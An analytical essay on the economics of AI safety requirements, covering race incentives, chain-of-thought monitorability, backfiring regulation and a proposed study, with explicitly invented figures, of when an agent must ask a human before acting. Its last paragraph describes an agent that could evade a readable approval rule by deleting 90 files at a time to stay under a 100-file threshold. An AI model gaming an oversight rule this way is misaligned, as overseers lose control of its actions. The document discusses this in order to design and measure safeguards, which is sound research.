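*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an economic argument for common rules. In its model, each company gets the full benefit of being faster but bears only part of the added risk of catastrophe. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It assumes, based on a published scenario, that three competing companies get through this period in 18 months. A common rule would stretch it to 69 months. If only one company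 slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way. The model is about speed rather than readability, but a readability requirement that reduced performance would also slow a company down, so the same incentives would apply.

Developers already face this problem with chains of thought. Davies and Bearman observe that most leading developers seem to consider monitorability important, but may each hesitate to make sacrifices for it unless assured that competitors will too. They propose that developers regularly publish five indicators, including how much better a monitor performs when it can read the reasoning as well as the actions. They also note that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its reduced monitorability, which suggests that damage to a company's reputation may not be a strong enough deterrent.

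One argument against a common requirement is that competition doesn't always reduce safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build products on another company's AI model and bear some of the cost when it fails. These firms will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally increases the provider's investment in safety. The argument applies only to harms that the firms pay for.

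A badly designed requirement can also backfire. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that invests in a general-purpose model's safety and a specialist firm that adds to it before selling a product. Suppose they share the revenue equally, each receives one unit of money per unit of final safety, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. These figures are invented, but the formulas are theirs:

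| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Product must reach 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Developer must reach 0.6 and product 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

When only the specialist has to meet a minimum of 0.9, the developer can stop investing, because the specialist has to make up the difference. The product is then less safe than it would be with no rule. Minimums for both firms make the product safer and raise both profits, because each firm can rely on the other to do its share. By the same logic, a law that required banks to explain their decisions but set no requirement for the companies that supply their models might discourage those companies from making the models easier to explain.

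A common requirement would also commit every developer to one standard of readability, which could turn out to be the wrong one. Davies and Bearman accept that preserving chains of thought would matter less if monitors came to do nearly as well using actions alone. In that case, developers would be giving up performance for very little benefit.

### A proposed study: when must an agent ask?

A study modelled on Zhang's could measure the cost of explanation for one narrow safety decision, such as when an AI agent must ask a human before it acts. It would estimate how much performance a readable check around the agent gives up, while the agent stays opaque. The following design is a proposal, and its figures are invented.

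The check either lets an action proceed or sends it to a reviewer. The researchers would record tens of thousands of actions in resettable copies of real computer systems. They could then run every action and see what damage it does, whereas Zhang never saw what a customer with a coupon would have spent without one. Before looking at the results, they would agree on a price for each kind of damage and for a reviewer's time.

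Researchers would optimise readable and opaque policies on the same data. A readable policy might be "ask before acting if the action can't be undone and affects files outside the project". The opaque policies should include a language model given the agent's full history. The researchers would fit the policies on one part of the data, choose the best of each kind on a second, and score those two on a third.

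Suppose the two winners treat 600 of 10,000 test actions differently. In 500 of these cases, the readable policy asks needlessly, at $2 each. In 60, it allows an action that does $40 of damage and that the opaque policy would have stopped, and in 40 it is the other way round. Each of these 100 mistakes loses $38, because the policy that makes it saves the $2 for asking. The cost of explanation is

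(500 × $2 + 60 × $38 − 40 × $38) / 10,000 = 17.6 cents per action.

The researchers would calculate the uncertainty from the difference between the two policies' losses on each action, which here gives a 95% interval of about 10 to 25 cents. The real interval would be wider because actions within one task resemble each other, so they should calculate it with whole tasks as the units.

Severe cases need a separate test, because few would turn up in ordinary records. The researchers could stage 2,000 of them, such as attempts to delete a backup. If the readable policy missed 1% and the opaque one missed 4%, and each miss cost $100,000, the readable policy would save an average of $3,000 per severe case. It would be the better choice if more than about one in 17,000 actions were severe cases. If the researchers published this break-even rate, each company could compare it with its own estimate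 of how common such cases are.

The researchers would also plant the same faults in both kinds of policy and count how many reviewers find. For example, they could remove a "not" from the sentence and retrain the network to make the same mistakes. They should leave some policies without faults so that they can count false alarms. If reviewers did 100 reviews of faulty policies of each kind, and found 60% of the faults in sentences and 40% of those in networks, the 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

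The agent might also learn to get around a rule it can read. If it has to ask before deleting more than 100 files, it could delete 90 at a time. The researchers should run the agent both with and without the rule in its instructions. If it causes more damage when it knows the rule, estimates based on the recorded actions understate how much safety the readable policy would give up in use.
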